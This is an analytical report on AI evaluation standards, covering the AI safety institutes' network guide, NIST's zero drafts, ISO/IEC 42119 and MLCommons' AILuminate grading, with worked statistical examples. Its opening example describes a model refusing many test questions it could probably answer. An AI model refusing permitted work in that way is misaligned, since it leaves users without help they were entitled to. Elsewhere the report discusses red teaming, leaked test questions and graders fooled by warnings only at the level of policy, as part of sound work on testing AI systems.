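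The evaluator sets aside 5 questions for exploration, 445 for tuning and 150 for the final score. With the same plain prompt, model X gets 62% of the tuning questions right and model Y gets 48%. The transcripts show that Y refuses many questions it could probably answer. A prompt that explains the purpose of the test removes most of these refusals. X improves when it has more room to reason. The evaluator keeps a separate prompt for each model but uses the same judge and rubric for both. If early answers reveal a flaw in the rubric, the evaluator corrects it and grades both models again.

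On the 150 unseen questions, X scores 66% and Y scores 70%. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the four-point difference is about plus or minus 10 points, so the evaluator cannot tell which model knows more. Swapping the sizes of the tuning and evaluation sets would narrow the margin to about 6 points, which is still too wide. X's 14-point lead with the plain prompt is too large to be chance. That lead would matter to a company that planned to use that prompt, but it would be a poor guide for a government worried about a determined user who keeps rewording the request.

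### What the guide leaves out

The evaluator in this example still cannot say how dangerous either model is, and the Network excludes most of the tests that would help determine this.

| Excluded from the guide | What a risk assessment would need it for |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and tests of refusals | Whether safeguards withstand people who try to defeat them |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a harmful way |
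| Agent evaluations | What a model does with tools over many steps |
| Human uplift studies | How much a model helps a person do something harmful |
| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Interpretation of results | What a given score means for a decision |

The Network also leaves out how to build new tests and the emerging field of open-world evaluations. It notes that many of its practices apply to agents too, and refers readers to other publications for the rest. Starting with the most settled kind of test is reasonable, but it limits how a standards committee could use the text. A formal standard based on this guide could specify how to measure certain capabilities, which is one input to a judgement about risk, but it could not support a certificate that a model is safe. A low score after thorough elicitation might be some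 reassurance, but after a high score the evaluator would still not know whether the model would misuse the ability, whether its safeguards would hold, or whether a novice could use its answers.

The guide also offers little guidance on languages and cultures, one of the areas of consensus from February and the subject of the Network's largest joint test. According to UK AISI, the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

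### The members' answers to the open questions

Some members took up the open questions in separate posts. Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote about disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian industry department. The institute wants evaluators to share as much as they safely can, including at a minimum the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and uncertainties, and any conflict of interest, such as their relationship with the developer.

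The institute would withhold datasets with dangerous content (such as weapons instructions), findings from adversarial tests that would help an attacker, and test questions that might leak into training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they made and validated it, and perhaps supply invented examples. Under the institute's approach, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as the Network's members can receive sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need a full account of the weaknesses in its own model.

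ISED's post argues that evaluators have to keep a large part of a test set secret, because a developer could use the published part to generate similar training questions. The Canadian institute suggests that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, are well placed to hold the secret questions. These bodies could then compare results with each other, but everyone else would have to trust them.

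The post also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, which overlaps with the interval for a model that scores 87, so the second may be no better. That conclusion is right for those two scores, but overlap is an unreliable test of whether a difference is significant. The intervals for scores of 83 and 93 also overlap, yet the difference is more than two standard errors and would usually count as significant.

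People use applications in which a developer has added document retrieval, filters or tools to a model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should invest in testing these systems as well as models. For example, a hospital's chatbot might give bad advice because it retrieved an outdated document, which testing the underlying model would not reveal. The paper says evaluators need to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and representative datasets, and choose meaningful thresholds for whether a system is fit for its purpose. They should measure both the result and how the system reached it, and use a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and people for scoring. A standard for such tests would mostly have to describe a procedure, as would one based on AI 200-2.

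France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, gave advice on evaluating with limited resources. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish which decision the work will inform and what results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where these give a signal. This saves money, but a light test usually involves little elicitation, so it could miss an ability that better prompts would reveal.

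The EU AI Office's Safety Unit also contributed to the series. The Canadian institute cites the unit's post on stating which opportunities or risks a test addresses, so the post apparently deals with the question about risk models. The institute expects report templates to be used more widely and wants them to stay flexible, because rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

### Consensus by questionnaire

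A project called Evals-Consensus used a more formal process, the Delphi method, to seek agreement on evaluation practices. In a typical Delphi study, experts rate proposals separately, see a summary of the group's ratings, then rate the proposals again. Answers are usually anonymous, so junior researchers can disagree with famous ones, and organisers can use the ratings to count how many people support each proposal. The project registered its protocol in advance and sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* names David Manheim as the project's head of methodology.

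Its first guidance followed a public consultation, as AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations, and how to report their results. Like the Network's guide, it covers documentation, but it also covers how to construct tests, which the Network left out.

The Network's list shows a standards committee what ten governments were willing to publish together. But UK AISI doesn't report votes or a threshold for agreement, and industry took part in the discussions without being a member. A Delphi study can show how strongly each group supports a practice and where companies and government institutes disagree, which would help the committee predict objections before a ballot. Individuals and organisations around the world also signed a public statement supporting the Evals-Consensus guidance.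 The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than the ratings, since people who disagree with a statement don't sign it.

### Its status as a standard

The Network's guide is not a formal standard and is not known to have been proposed as one. The guide, UK AISI's announcement and the Canadian post don't mention any submission to an SDO or formal liaison with one. UK AISI and the Canadian institute both mention continued coordination with standards bodies, but neither names a body or a project.

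If a national standards body proposed the text, a working group would have to rewrite much of it. Most of the advice tells evaluators what they "should" do, which in an ISO document marks a recommendation. Requirements use "shall", so the group would have to decide which practices are essential and how a reader could check them. It would also have to settle the vocabulary. The Network calls a single set of tasks an evaluation and a collection of them a testing run, but acknowledges in a footnote that others call the first a benchmark and the second an evaluation. Capability elicitation, the subject of the Network's most detailed advice, is called performance optimisation in AI 800-2.

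## NIST's zero drafts: texts written to be handed to a standards body

NIST's zero drafts, unlike the Network's guide, are meant to be complete preliminary standards, written from the start in the form a committee needs. NIST launched the project as a pilot in March 2025. It writes each draft with public input and plans to submit the result to a standards development organization as a proposal for a new project.

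The project responds to two complaints that NIST kept hearing about AI standards. People wanted them soon, before governance frameworks fragmented and the technology moved on. They also wanted a wider range of people to contribute, including researchers from other disciplines and those affected by AI systems, many of whom do not normally take part in standards work. Doing both is hard because committees reach agreement through discussion, and more participants usually have more to discuss.

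NIST's solution is to consult widely first, while the text is still informal. People who would never join a committee can email comments in any format or speak at a listening session hosted by another organisation. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide deck by project leader Dunietz, also lists the NIST AI Consortium and the AI Standards Coordination Working Group as sources of input. If this works, the committee receives a text that already addresses many of the likely objections.

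### From topic to proposal

NIST first presented the idea at a symposium in September 2024, according to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards 'Zero Drafts' pilot project* (2025). NIST proposed four topics: testing (TEVV), documentation of AI systems and data, terminology for the design of AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarking. After hearing from the public, it chose the first two and adjusted their scope to limit overlap with standards projects under way.

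For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it after further comments, and submits the result. The comments become part of the public record.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | NIST launches the pilot |
| July 2025 | Outline on testing; comments until 12 September |
| September 2025 | Extended outline on documentation; comments until 17 October |
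| July 2026 | First full draft, on documentation; comments until 16 September |

Both texts are meant for INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would decide whether to propose each text as a new project, and SC 42's members would then hold their usual vote on whether to accept it. If SC 42 accepts a text, NIST does not expect to keep maintaining its own version.

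By 5 December 2026, NIST had not announced a submission to INCITS/AI or any other body, so the documentation text was still a government draft. NIST had also not released a final version of that text or a full draft on testing, which is the task of one of the consortium's groups. NIST may still use comments sent after the September deadline in its contributions to later standards work, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

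### The testing outline

NIST's *Outline* (2025) on testing begins by distinguishing four terms that people in AI use inconsistently. *Evaluation*, the broadest, means determining how far something meets documented criteria, by a clear method, using numbers, qualitative judgement or both. *Verification* is evaluation that checks whether a product meets its specification, and *validation* is evaluation that checks whether it suits its intended use. *Testing* is one of many evaluation methods and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure particular characteristics.

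Suppose an insurer orders a model called Heron to sort written claims by type, and specifies at least 90% accuracy on a fixed set of 1,000 claims. The supplier verifies Heron by testing it on the set, where it sorts 920 claims correctly. The insurer then tries Heron in its own office, where many claims arrive as scanned handwritten letters. A separate program turns the scans into text and makes many mistakes. In interviews, the staff report that correcting Heron's output takes longer than sorting the claims by hand. Heron therefore fails validation, based on interviews rather than a test.

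The supplier needed only the specification, but the insurer had to know how its own office worked. NIST expects this to be a common difficulty with AI. Developers often don't know how customers will use their models, and customers know what they need but lack the developers' technical knowledge.

NIST takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, a standard on quality management, and bases its definition of testing on ISO's conformity assessment standards. It wants the vocabulary to match that of fields such as medicine and nuclear energy, because audits increasingly include AI test results alongside other results. "Red teaming" has several conflicting meanings within AI, some of which also conflict with its use elsewhere. NIST's broad definition of "evaluation" also conflicts with the narrower one in the Network's guide.

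The next part of the outline covers what an organisation needs to evaluate a system well. The organisation starts from its objectives, which might concern security, physical safety, privacy or efficiency. It turns these into criteria that someone can assess, with input from people who have an interest in the result. Then it chooses methods that fit its budget and technical means, and makes sure the assessors have enough support and independence. After the evaluation, it responds to the findings and updates the criteria.

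Evaluators can easily make mistakes when turning objectives into criteria. In NIST's example, an organisation wants to know whether a system is secure but examines only the model inside it. The results may be accurate for the model but miss weaknesses in the rest of the infrastructure. NIST adds that evaluation may never fully settle some objectives, including certain heavily debated ethical ones.

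The methods also have limits, mostly because AI systems are complex in several ways. Nobody can readily analyse how a large model reaches its outputs, and its training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Engineers usually manage complicated technology by testing each part separately and then testing the parts together, but a model's unpredictable behaviour can affect everything built on top of it. Users add more uncertainty, since a system that works well in an evaluation may perform differently when people interact with it differently.

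Evaluators therefore cannot test every combination. A system with ten settings and three options for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, configurations before anyone varies the input. Evaluators have to sample, so many of their findings will be probabilities, and they need a sample that supports conclusions about the cases they did not test. The findings also go out of date as the system or its surroundings change, so an organisation may have to repeat the evaluation regularly.

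Evaluators also have to decide how precisely to define what they measure. For example, they could break user satisfaction down into quantities that software can record, such as how often people abandon a task. This would make the results more consistent, but it might miss much of what people mean by satisfaction. A survey could leave the concept broad, but it would be less precise and probably more expensive. NIST recommends that evaluators explain such choices in more detail than reports in other fields usually do, and that they also explain what they could not measure and how uncertain the results are.

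NIST does not prescribe particular tests, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly. It plans to describe common methods in an appendix, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and acknowledges that the list will be incomplete. It makes a partial exception for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the methods for testing such models are relatively mature. When it announced the outline, NIST (2025) explained that the standard would provide a general framework into which current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing could fit. NIST took a similar view in AI 200-2, which ANSI contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests".

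Leaving out specific tests is defensible because a list from 2025 could be out of date before a committee voted on it. But without specific tests, the standard would do little to prevent disagreements like those in the Network's joint tests, though fuller reports would help readers find out why two scores differ.

### A form for describing a model

The documentation draft is much closer to a usable standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for describing datasets and another for models. Both are for documents that an organisation publishes, even if the dataset or model itself stays private. Industry in particular had told NIST that a common format would reduce the time and expertise needed to write and use such documents.

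NIST wrote the text in ISO's language, which uses "shall" to mark a requirement. Because NIST is a US government agency, it explains that these requirements are not regulations. Only those who claim to follow the document have to meet them.

The model template has eight main fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Anyone can adapt the templates to a particular setting by writing a *profile*, which can add fields or make optional ones compulsory but cannot loosen the basic requirements. A profile for medical datasets, for example, would probably require a privacy policy, while one for images of the night sky would not. The draft includes default profiles meant to suit many organisations.

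Heron's supplier might fill in part of the default model profile as follows. Some fields are required or recommended only under certain conditions, so the middle column shows each field's status for Heron.

| Field | Status for Heron | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Required | Reads English text and returns one of 12 types of insurance claim; 2 billion parameters |
| Licence | Required | Commercial licence; buyers may not resell the model |
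| Intended task | Recommended | Sorting written insurance claims by type |
| Limitations | Recommended | Unreliable on text with many spelling or scanning errors |
| Training dataset reference | Recommended | 400,000 past claims with names removed; see separate dataset document |
| Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended | 920 of 1,000 claims correct (92%) |
| Evaluation reliability | Optional | 95% interval of 90% to 94%; one run; no other laboratory has repeated the test |
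| Third-party evaluation | Optional | None |

A buyer would learn a lot from this, but the supplier could leave out most of it and still conform. The basic template requires only enough information to identify the model, so a page with little more than Heron's name and version number would meet it. The default profile requires more, but it only recommends including test results, so a supplier could publish none and still truthfully claim to follow it.

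The default profile for datasets is stricter. If a dataset has a defined purpose, the provider must describe how it checked that the data suit that purpose. If there is already public evidence of harm from the dataset or similar ones, the provider must also publish a risk analysis. For models, the profile only recommends a risk analysis in that case. The draft explicitly allows buyers and certification schemes to make the recommended fields compulsory. Until they do, readers will not be able to tell from a claim of conformity whether anyone has tested the model.

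If developers filled in the draft's evaluation fields thoroughly, other laboratories would also know which data and methods produced a score and could try to repeat it. A field for the reproducibility of results would let developers report the outcome of those attempts. The field is optional, so developers whose results reproduce poorly can leave it blank.

Amironesei and Dunietz also ask reviewers whether the fields are distinct enough for different people to fill them in consistently. An experiment could answer this better than opinions. Several organisations could describe the same model from the same records, and NIST could count how often they put the same information in the same field. This would be an interlaboratory comparison like those done for ceramics, but much cheaper. The draft invites organisations to try the templates and share what they learn, but NIST has not announced such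 a joint trial.

### What commenters wanted changed

Heron's trouble with handwritten letters came from the program that read the scans. The supplier's document would not have to describe that program, because the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. That definition excludes the rest of the system, including filters that check the model's output.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, objected to this exclusion in its comments on the September 2025 outline. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group had found several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. It wanted NIST to recognise the subject's importance and commit to future work on it, but did not insist that this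 standard include the frameworks. It also asked for more practical advice to help organisations decide what to document and adapt the templates to their size.

NIST kept the exclusion in the July 2026 draft. Amironesei and Dunietz write that there is too little literature on system documentation to build a standard on, which is hard to reconcile with the group's findings. Their better reason is that they could find no principled way to include some components, such as output filters, without describing entire systems, and they ask reviewers to suggest one. They leave the subject to future work, which partly meets the group's request, although NIST had already called it a natural extension for later in its *Extended Outline* (2025). The draft also recommends matching the amount of documentation to an organisation's size and resources, and its default profiles give smaller organisations a starting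 point.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, raised the most basic objection on testing. It argued in its comments on the July 2025 outline that TEVV is only one approach to evaluation, alongside others such as benchmarking, adversarial safety tests, measurement of underlying abilities, open-ended exploration and studies of AI in use. It wanted NIST to explain how these approaches fit together.

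The disagreement is partly about words, since NIST's definition of evaluation is broad enough to cover most of that list. Exploration is an exception because NIST defines evaluation as a judgement against documented criteria, and people exploring a model are often looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to write criteria for. A standard that recognised only planned evaluation could lead organisations to neglect exploration or leave its results out of their reports.

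Hugging Face also wanted more measurement science in the standard, including construct validity and test-retest reliability (roughly what metrologists call repeatability). NIST had already planned to discuss validity and reliability, but Hugging Face asked for accepted thresholds and rules for reporting them. Thresholds would make the standard more useful to certifiers, but they would be hard to justify because nobody has run enough interlaboratory comparisons to know what agreement to expect.

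The company made a stronger case for rules on leaked test questions and saturated benchmarks. It asked NIST to recommend regular checks for leaks, a place to report them, and criteria for retiring benchmarks. It cited an analysis that found roughly 3% of benchmark questions in public sources and a 15% drop in performance without the leak. If only 3% of the questions are affected, fixing the leak can lower the overall score by at most three percentage points. The 15% therefore probably refers to the affected questions alone, which would change the overall score by about half a point. That is small for most purposes, but it could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

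NIST has not yet published its full draft on testing, so it has not responded to Hugging Face's comments there. Its draft on documentation recommends versions that both people and machines can read. Hugging Face had asked for the same for test results, though other commenters may have wanted it too. Hugging Face had also suggested building on existing formats such as model cards, the short descriptions that developers often publish with a model. This would suit Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public models, but it would also spare developers from describing each model twice.

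### Whether a fuller draft saves time

The case for zero drafts is that a committee can agree faster on a text that many people have already improved. NIST took 16 months from launch to its first full draft. If that draft let a working group finish in two years instead of ISO's default three, the committee would save 12 months, but the standard would still arrive later than if the committee had started in March 2025. This comparison is a little unfair to NIST, because the 16 months included choosing topics and setting up a new process. The full draft came less than eleven months after the documentation outline. Even so, the process may well save more time for the committee than for everyone else.

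The zero-draft process could also give one country's agency a large influence over the final standard. People from any country can comment on a zero draft, but NIST decides what to do with their comments, and it describes the drafts as ultimately its own proposals. When other countries first get a vote, the text already has a scope, a vocabulary and a structure. A delegation that wanted the standard to cover whole AI systems would have to persuade the others to reopen a nearly finished document. Changing the definition of evaluation would be harder still, because the rest of the testing framework depends on it.

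NIST expects standards bodies to change the texts, and the United States has one vote in SC 42, like every other participating country. Every standard needs a first draft, and ISO's rules already allow a proposer to submit one that a few companies wrote in private. A draft developed through public outlines and comments is an improvement on that.

But NIST can also influence the standard in ways other than voting. In the 2025 outlines, it said it would have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor. In the July 2026 draft, it expects to "contribute heavily" while remaining one voice among many. Experts who spent more than a year writing a text will know its details better than anyone else in the working group and will have answers ready for most objections. NIST's political goals could also make other delegations slower to accept a zero draft, however good the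 text is. In its March 2026 slides, NIST lists positioning the United States as "preeminent" in AI standards among its aims.

No earlier case shows which effect is stronger. The AI Risk Management Framework doesn't settle the question, because standards writers have only cited it and NIST still controls the text. NIST would give up control of a zero draft by handing it to an SDO, and no SDO has received one yet. Dunietz also treats as open whether the process can speed up standards work and broaden participation.

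If INCITS/AI and SC 42 accept the documentation draft, it may move quickly, because it requires so little that few countries will have much reason to oppose it. Quick progress would therefore be weak evidence that the zero-draft method works. The testing draft would be a better trial, since countries are more likely to disagree about its definitions, and anyone could compare the published standard with NIST's text to see how much the committee had changed.

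## MLCommons, Singapore and the ISO/IEC standards on AI testing

NIST has not yet submitted its draft on AI testing, but SC 42 is already writing a series of documents on the subject, ISO/IEC 42119. Singapore's government proposed the part on generative AI, and MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers that runs widely used AI benchmarks, is contributing to it. Both had their own tests before joining the committee's work, and the standard will have to leave out most of what determines a score in those tests.

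### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO listed four parts in June 2026. All are technical specifications, the type of document that suits a subject still in development.

| Part | Title | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis of AI systems | Second draft registered for approval |
| 7 | Red teaming | Registered as a new project |
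| 8 | Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI | Registered as a new project |

Part 2 applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. According to ISO (2025), the 34-page document contains requirements and guidance for choosing tests based on the risks of a system and of how people develop and maintain it. Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC CD TS 42119-2*, shows that SC 42 registered the project in February 2022 and that members were still considering a committee draft in December 2024. The work took three years and nine months in total. The committee draft was meant to describe testing techniques, while the published version sets requirements and gives guidance.

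Part 3 covers ways of checking a system, including simulation and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. NIST's plan cited this project under its earlier number, TS 17847. A first draft reached the approval stage but went back to the committee in October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025). In August 2026 the American standards body's online shop still listed the second draft as the latest text (ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026)). Part 3 was registered in November 2022 (Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*), so by then it had taken as long as Part 2 took in total.

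Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming for any kind of AI. Part 8 covers generative AI systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots. ISO describes Part 8's subject as quality assessment, which includes safety. ISO's August bulletin (ISO, 2026) lists the committee drafts registered in July. Neither part is among them, so both were probably still with their working group.

More parts may follow. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) mentions six others, including an introduction to the series, and places two of them more than five years away. The plan also gives the number 8 to a document on systems that keep learning, but that document does not appear in ISO's catalogue.

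### Singapore's route into the committee

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation developed a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, as well as Moonshot, the software from the joint tests. The kit is guidance, so Singapore needed other countries to accept a project before the kit's approach could become part of an international standard.

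On 20 April 2026, as SC 42 began a week of meetings in Singapore, the government announced that it had proposed Part 8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says Part 8 builds on the starter kit, IMDA's AI Verify toolkit and a pilot programme for AI assurance, and calls it the first international standard of its kind.

Part 8 was not a standard in April, but the project was further along than Singapore's announcement suggests. The vote on whether to start it closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's record (ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*). The German standards body's record (DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*) gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date and lists it under a working group that SC 42 shares with the software engineering committee. Both of that group's convenors in November 2024 came from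 the British delegation (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Singapore's announcement confirms who proposed the project but not who is leading the writing, because it names no editor.

BSI, Britain's standards body, has published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. It argues that Parts 2 and 3 are too general to help someone test a chatbot, and that the people who do such tests use inconsistent methods. It describes red teaming and benchmarking as complementary, and limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes tampering with a model's training data.

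The proposal cites the Network's first two joint tests, along with Moonshot and the UK institute's Inspect, which directly links the AI safety institutes' experiments to a project in a standards body. But it uses the joint tests only as evidence that institutes combine several methods. It omits their most useful finding for a standards writer, which was how much a score can depend on the prompt, the token limit and the program that reads the answers.

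The standard is meant to set out what an assessment should cover and how to approach it, but not figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Omitting these figures makes the standard easier to agree on, but makes results from different laboratories less likely to be comparable. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts that a tester might choose. A laboratory that tries 100 prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers, since 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37. A laboratory that tries 1,000 would almost certainly see at least one. Both laboratories could be following the standard, even if the first accurately reported finding no harmful answers.

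The working group could require every report to state how many prompts the laboratory used and the highest failure rate consistent with the result, without setting a required number of prompts. After 100 prompts with no harmful answers, that rate is about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. A buyer could then see that a clean result from 1,000 prompts is stronger evidence than one from 100.

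Part 8 also depends on other unfinished work. The proposal relies on Part 7 for red teaming and on ISO/IEC 23282, which was still a committee draft in June 2026, for methods of evaluating language systems. If Part 8 takes as long as Part 2 did, it will appear around June 2029. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that Singapore's officials have warned that standards have to keep pace with the technology.

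In October 2026, IMDA released a second starter kit, this one for AI agents, with a four-step approach that includes identifying risks and designing tests (Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it reaches and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Much of that lies outside Part 8, which deals with text inputs and outputs. Singapore already has guidance on agents, though its proposal on chatbots is still at an early stage.

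### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations and became known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the performance of machine-learning systems. In December 2024 it released a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The first version used more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The categories include violent crime, self-harm and privacy.

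Developers can practise on a public set of prompts, but MLCommons bases its official grades on a hidden set. An evaluator built from AI models checks each answer for violations of the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons then compares the share of violating answers with the share from reference models and publishes the result as a label on a scale from Poor to Excellent. A model earns Excellent only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are violating, regardless of the reference models' results.

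The following figures are invented to show how a model gets its label. A model answers 10,000 hidden prompts, and the evaluator marks 240 of the answers as violating, a rate of 2.4%. The reference models have a rate of 2.0%, so the model's rate is 1.2 times theirs. If Good covers 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate and Fair covers 1.5 to 3 times, the model is rated Good.

Chance in the choice of prompts hardly matters here. The standard error of the model's rate is

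√(0.024 × 0.976 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0015

so the 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 2.7%. Set against a fixed reference rate of 2.0%, every value in that interval still earns a Good. Mistakes by the evaluator and changes in the reference models can do more damage.

| Situation | Model | Reference | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.2 | Good |
| True rates, if the evaluator missed a third of all violations | 3.6% | 3.0% | 1.2 | Good |
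| True rates, if it missed a third of the model's violations only | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.8 | Fair |
| As measured, after a change to safer reference models | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.4 | Fair |

The second row shows the advantage of grading against a reference. If the evaluator is equally lenient with every model, the error cancels out and the label is still right, even though both rates are wrong. The error does not cancel if one model has a habit that the evaluator misjudges. In the Network's second joint test, for example, the AI judge often accepted a harmful answer because it opened with a warning. A model that always opened with warnings would get a better label than it should. Testers therefore need to check the evaluator against people on each model, or at least on each model that writes in an unusual way, rather than just once.

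In the last row, the same model gets a different label because the reference has changed. A buyer comparing labels from consecutive years would need to know this.

A single label can also hide a bad result in one category. If the 10,000 prompts are spread evenly over the twelve hazards, each hazard has about 833. A model could give 100 of its 240 violating answers on self-harm, a rate of 12% in that category, and still be rated Good overall. A company that wants a chatbot for teenagers should check the self-harm result before the overall label.

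### What MLCommons contributes to ISO

ISO lists MLCommons as a Category A liaison of SC 42. Like VAMAS in its own field, it can therefore contribute to the work but not vote.

After an SC 42 meeting in Sydney, MLCommons reported that Parts 2 and 3 of the series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardized test methods. Being cited as an example in a technical specification helps an organisation's reputation, but examples aren't requirements, so a company could follow Part 2 in full without running AILuminate. MLCommons also said both parts were at the publication stage, which was premature for Part 3 because its first draft had to go back to the committee.

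The consortium is also contributing to Part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to putting the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. For Part 8, it is interested in what makes benchmarks useful and how to keep them relevant as models improve. It wants the guide to show organisations how to use benchmarks throughout a system's life instead of once before release. ISO listed both as newly registered projects in June 2026. MLCommons does not identify any passage it wrote, so its influence on the text is hard to judge until drafts appear.

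MLCommons and Singapore already had a working relationship when they came to Part 8. MLCommons (2024) announced an agreement with AI Verify to work on a common safety benchmark for generative AI, a little over a year before the vote on Singapore's proposal closed. Their cooperation probably makes the drafting easier, but it also means that other delegations should not count their support for the same approach in the working group as two independent opinions.

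### What a benchmark has to leave behind

A standard has to contain what a reader needs to follow the method, but AILuminate depends on keeping its hidden prompts and its evaluator secret. Anyone can buy Part 2 from ISO for 159 Swiss francs, and if it included the hidden prompts, a developer could train a model on them. With a copy of the evaluator, a developer could adjust a model until the evaluator passed its answers, whether or not they were harmless.

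Even prompts that stay secret become less useful over time, because developers fix the weaknesses they exposed and users find new ways to get round safeguards. MLCommons can replace prompts whenever it chooses, and it extended AILuminate to more languages within six months of the first release. SC 42 took about eleven months just to move Part 2 from committee draft to publication. A standard that named particular reference models would have the same problem, because by the time it was published those models might be much worse than anything on sale, and almost every new model would then earn at least Very Good, the label just below Excellent.

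The usual answer is to standardize the testing procedure and leave the test items out of the standard. The proposal for Part 8 does this by ruling out figures. MLCommons argues for the same division of labour, in which bodies such as ISO agree on broad objectives and qualitative requirements, and benchmark organisations turn them into measurements that they can update quickly. It argues that measurements are needed because a language model, unlike a bridge that an engineer can expect to stay as designed, can answer the same question differently each time, so reviewing its design does not show how reliable it is.

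NIST's reference bars also stayed separate from the ceramics standard ISO 18756, but they did not have to be secret. A laboratory that wants to check its own safety test against AILuminate's official grades cannot get the hidden prompts, so it has to trust the grades.

Because the standard leaves out the test items, two organisations could each build a benchmark by the procedure in Part 8, choose different prompts and evaluators, and give the same chatbot different labels. Enterprise Singapore expects the standard to improve reproducibility and comparability. It could improve both for repeated runs of one benchmark and help people find out why two benchmarks disagree, but it would not make their labels interchangeable.

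A procedure could still address much of the ageing problem by requiring a version number on every label and requiring the operator to run the old and new prompts on the same models before switching. If those models violate the rules on 2.4% of the old prompts and 3.0% of the new ones, the new set is harder, and a later model that gets 3.0% on it is not necessarily less safe than an earlier model that got 2.4% on the old set. Examination boards use a similar method to compare results from different years. No committee would need to see the prompts, and SC 42 would not have to revise the standard each time they changed.

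### Companies that help write the test

Some of MLCommons' supporters make the models that its benchmarks measure. In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme for AI reliability, backed by Google, Microsoft, the chip maker Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG (MLCommons (2026)). AI developers also take part in the working group that develops AILuminate.

The consortium's main answer is that developers cannot prepare for the official test. MLCommons (2025) states that none of the models it graded had advance exposure to the prompts or access to the evaluator, and describes the result as independent. Many published benchmarks have neither safeguard. Both protect against a developer who wants to cheat on the test, but not against a group of developers who want an easier one, because they can argue for lenient rules without seeing the prompts.

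In the worked example, a model with a true rate of 1.8 times the reference would be rated Fair. If the working group raised the upper limit of Good from 1.5 to 2, the same model would be rated Good, even though every prompt had stayed secret. Choosing weaker reference models or narrowing the definition of a violating answer would have the same effect. MLCommons' published material contains no evidence that members have done any of this, but its safeguards would not reveal it if they had.

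Developers are still worth including because they know how their models fail, and because each has an interest in stopping its competitors from biasing the rules in their own favour. Competition is a weaker check on choices that favour all developers, such as a lenient threshold for a Good rating.

MLCommons has also sought outside scrutiny. According to its *AILuminate v1.0 benchmark supporting resources*, researchers at the UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, helped build a benchmark that rates how reliable other benchmarks are. They worked with participants in MLCommons' own working group, so it is not a fully external audit.

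MLCommons cites the crash-test ratings of the New Car Assessment Program as an example of what rigorous testing can do. It credits them with raising the market share of five-star cars in one large market from almost zero to more than 86% over several decades. The comparison fairly supports public grades, but it is awkward for a consortium whose members include AI developers, because the US road safety agency started the first of these programmes and carmakers do not decide how many stars a crash result earns.

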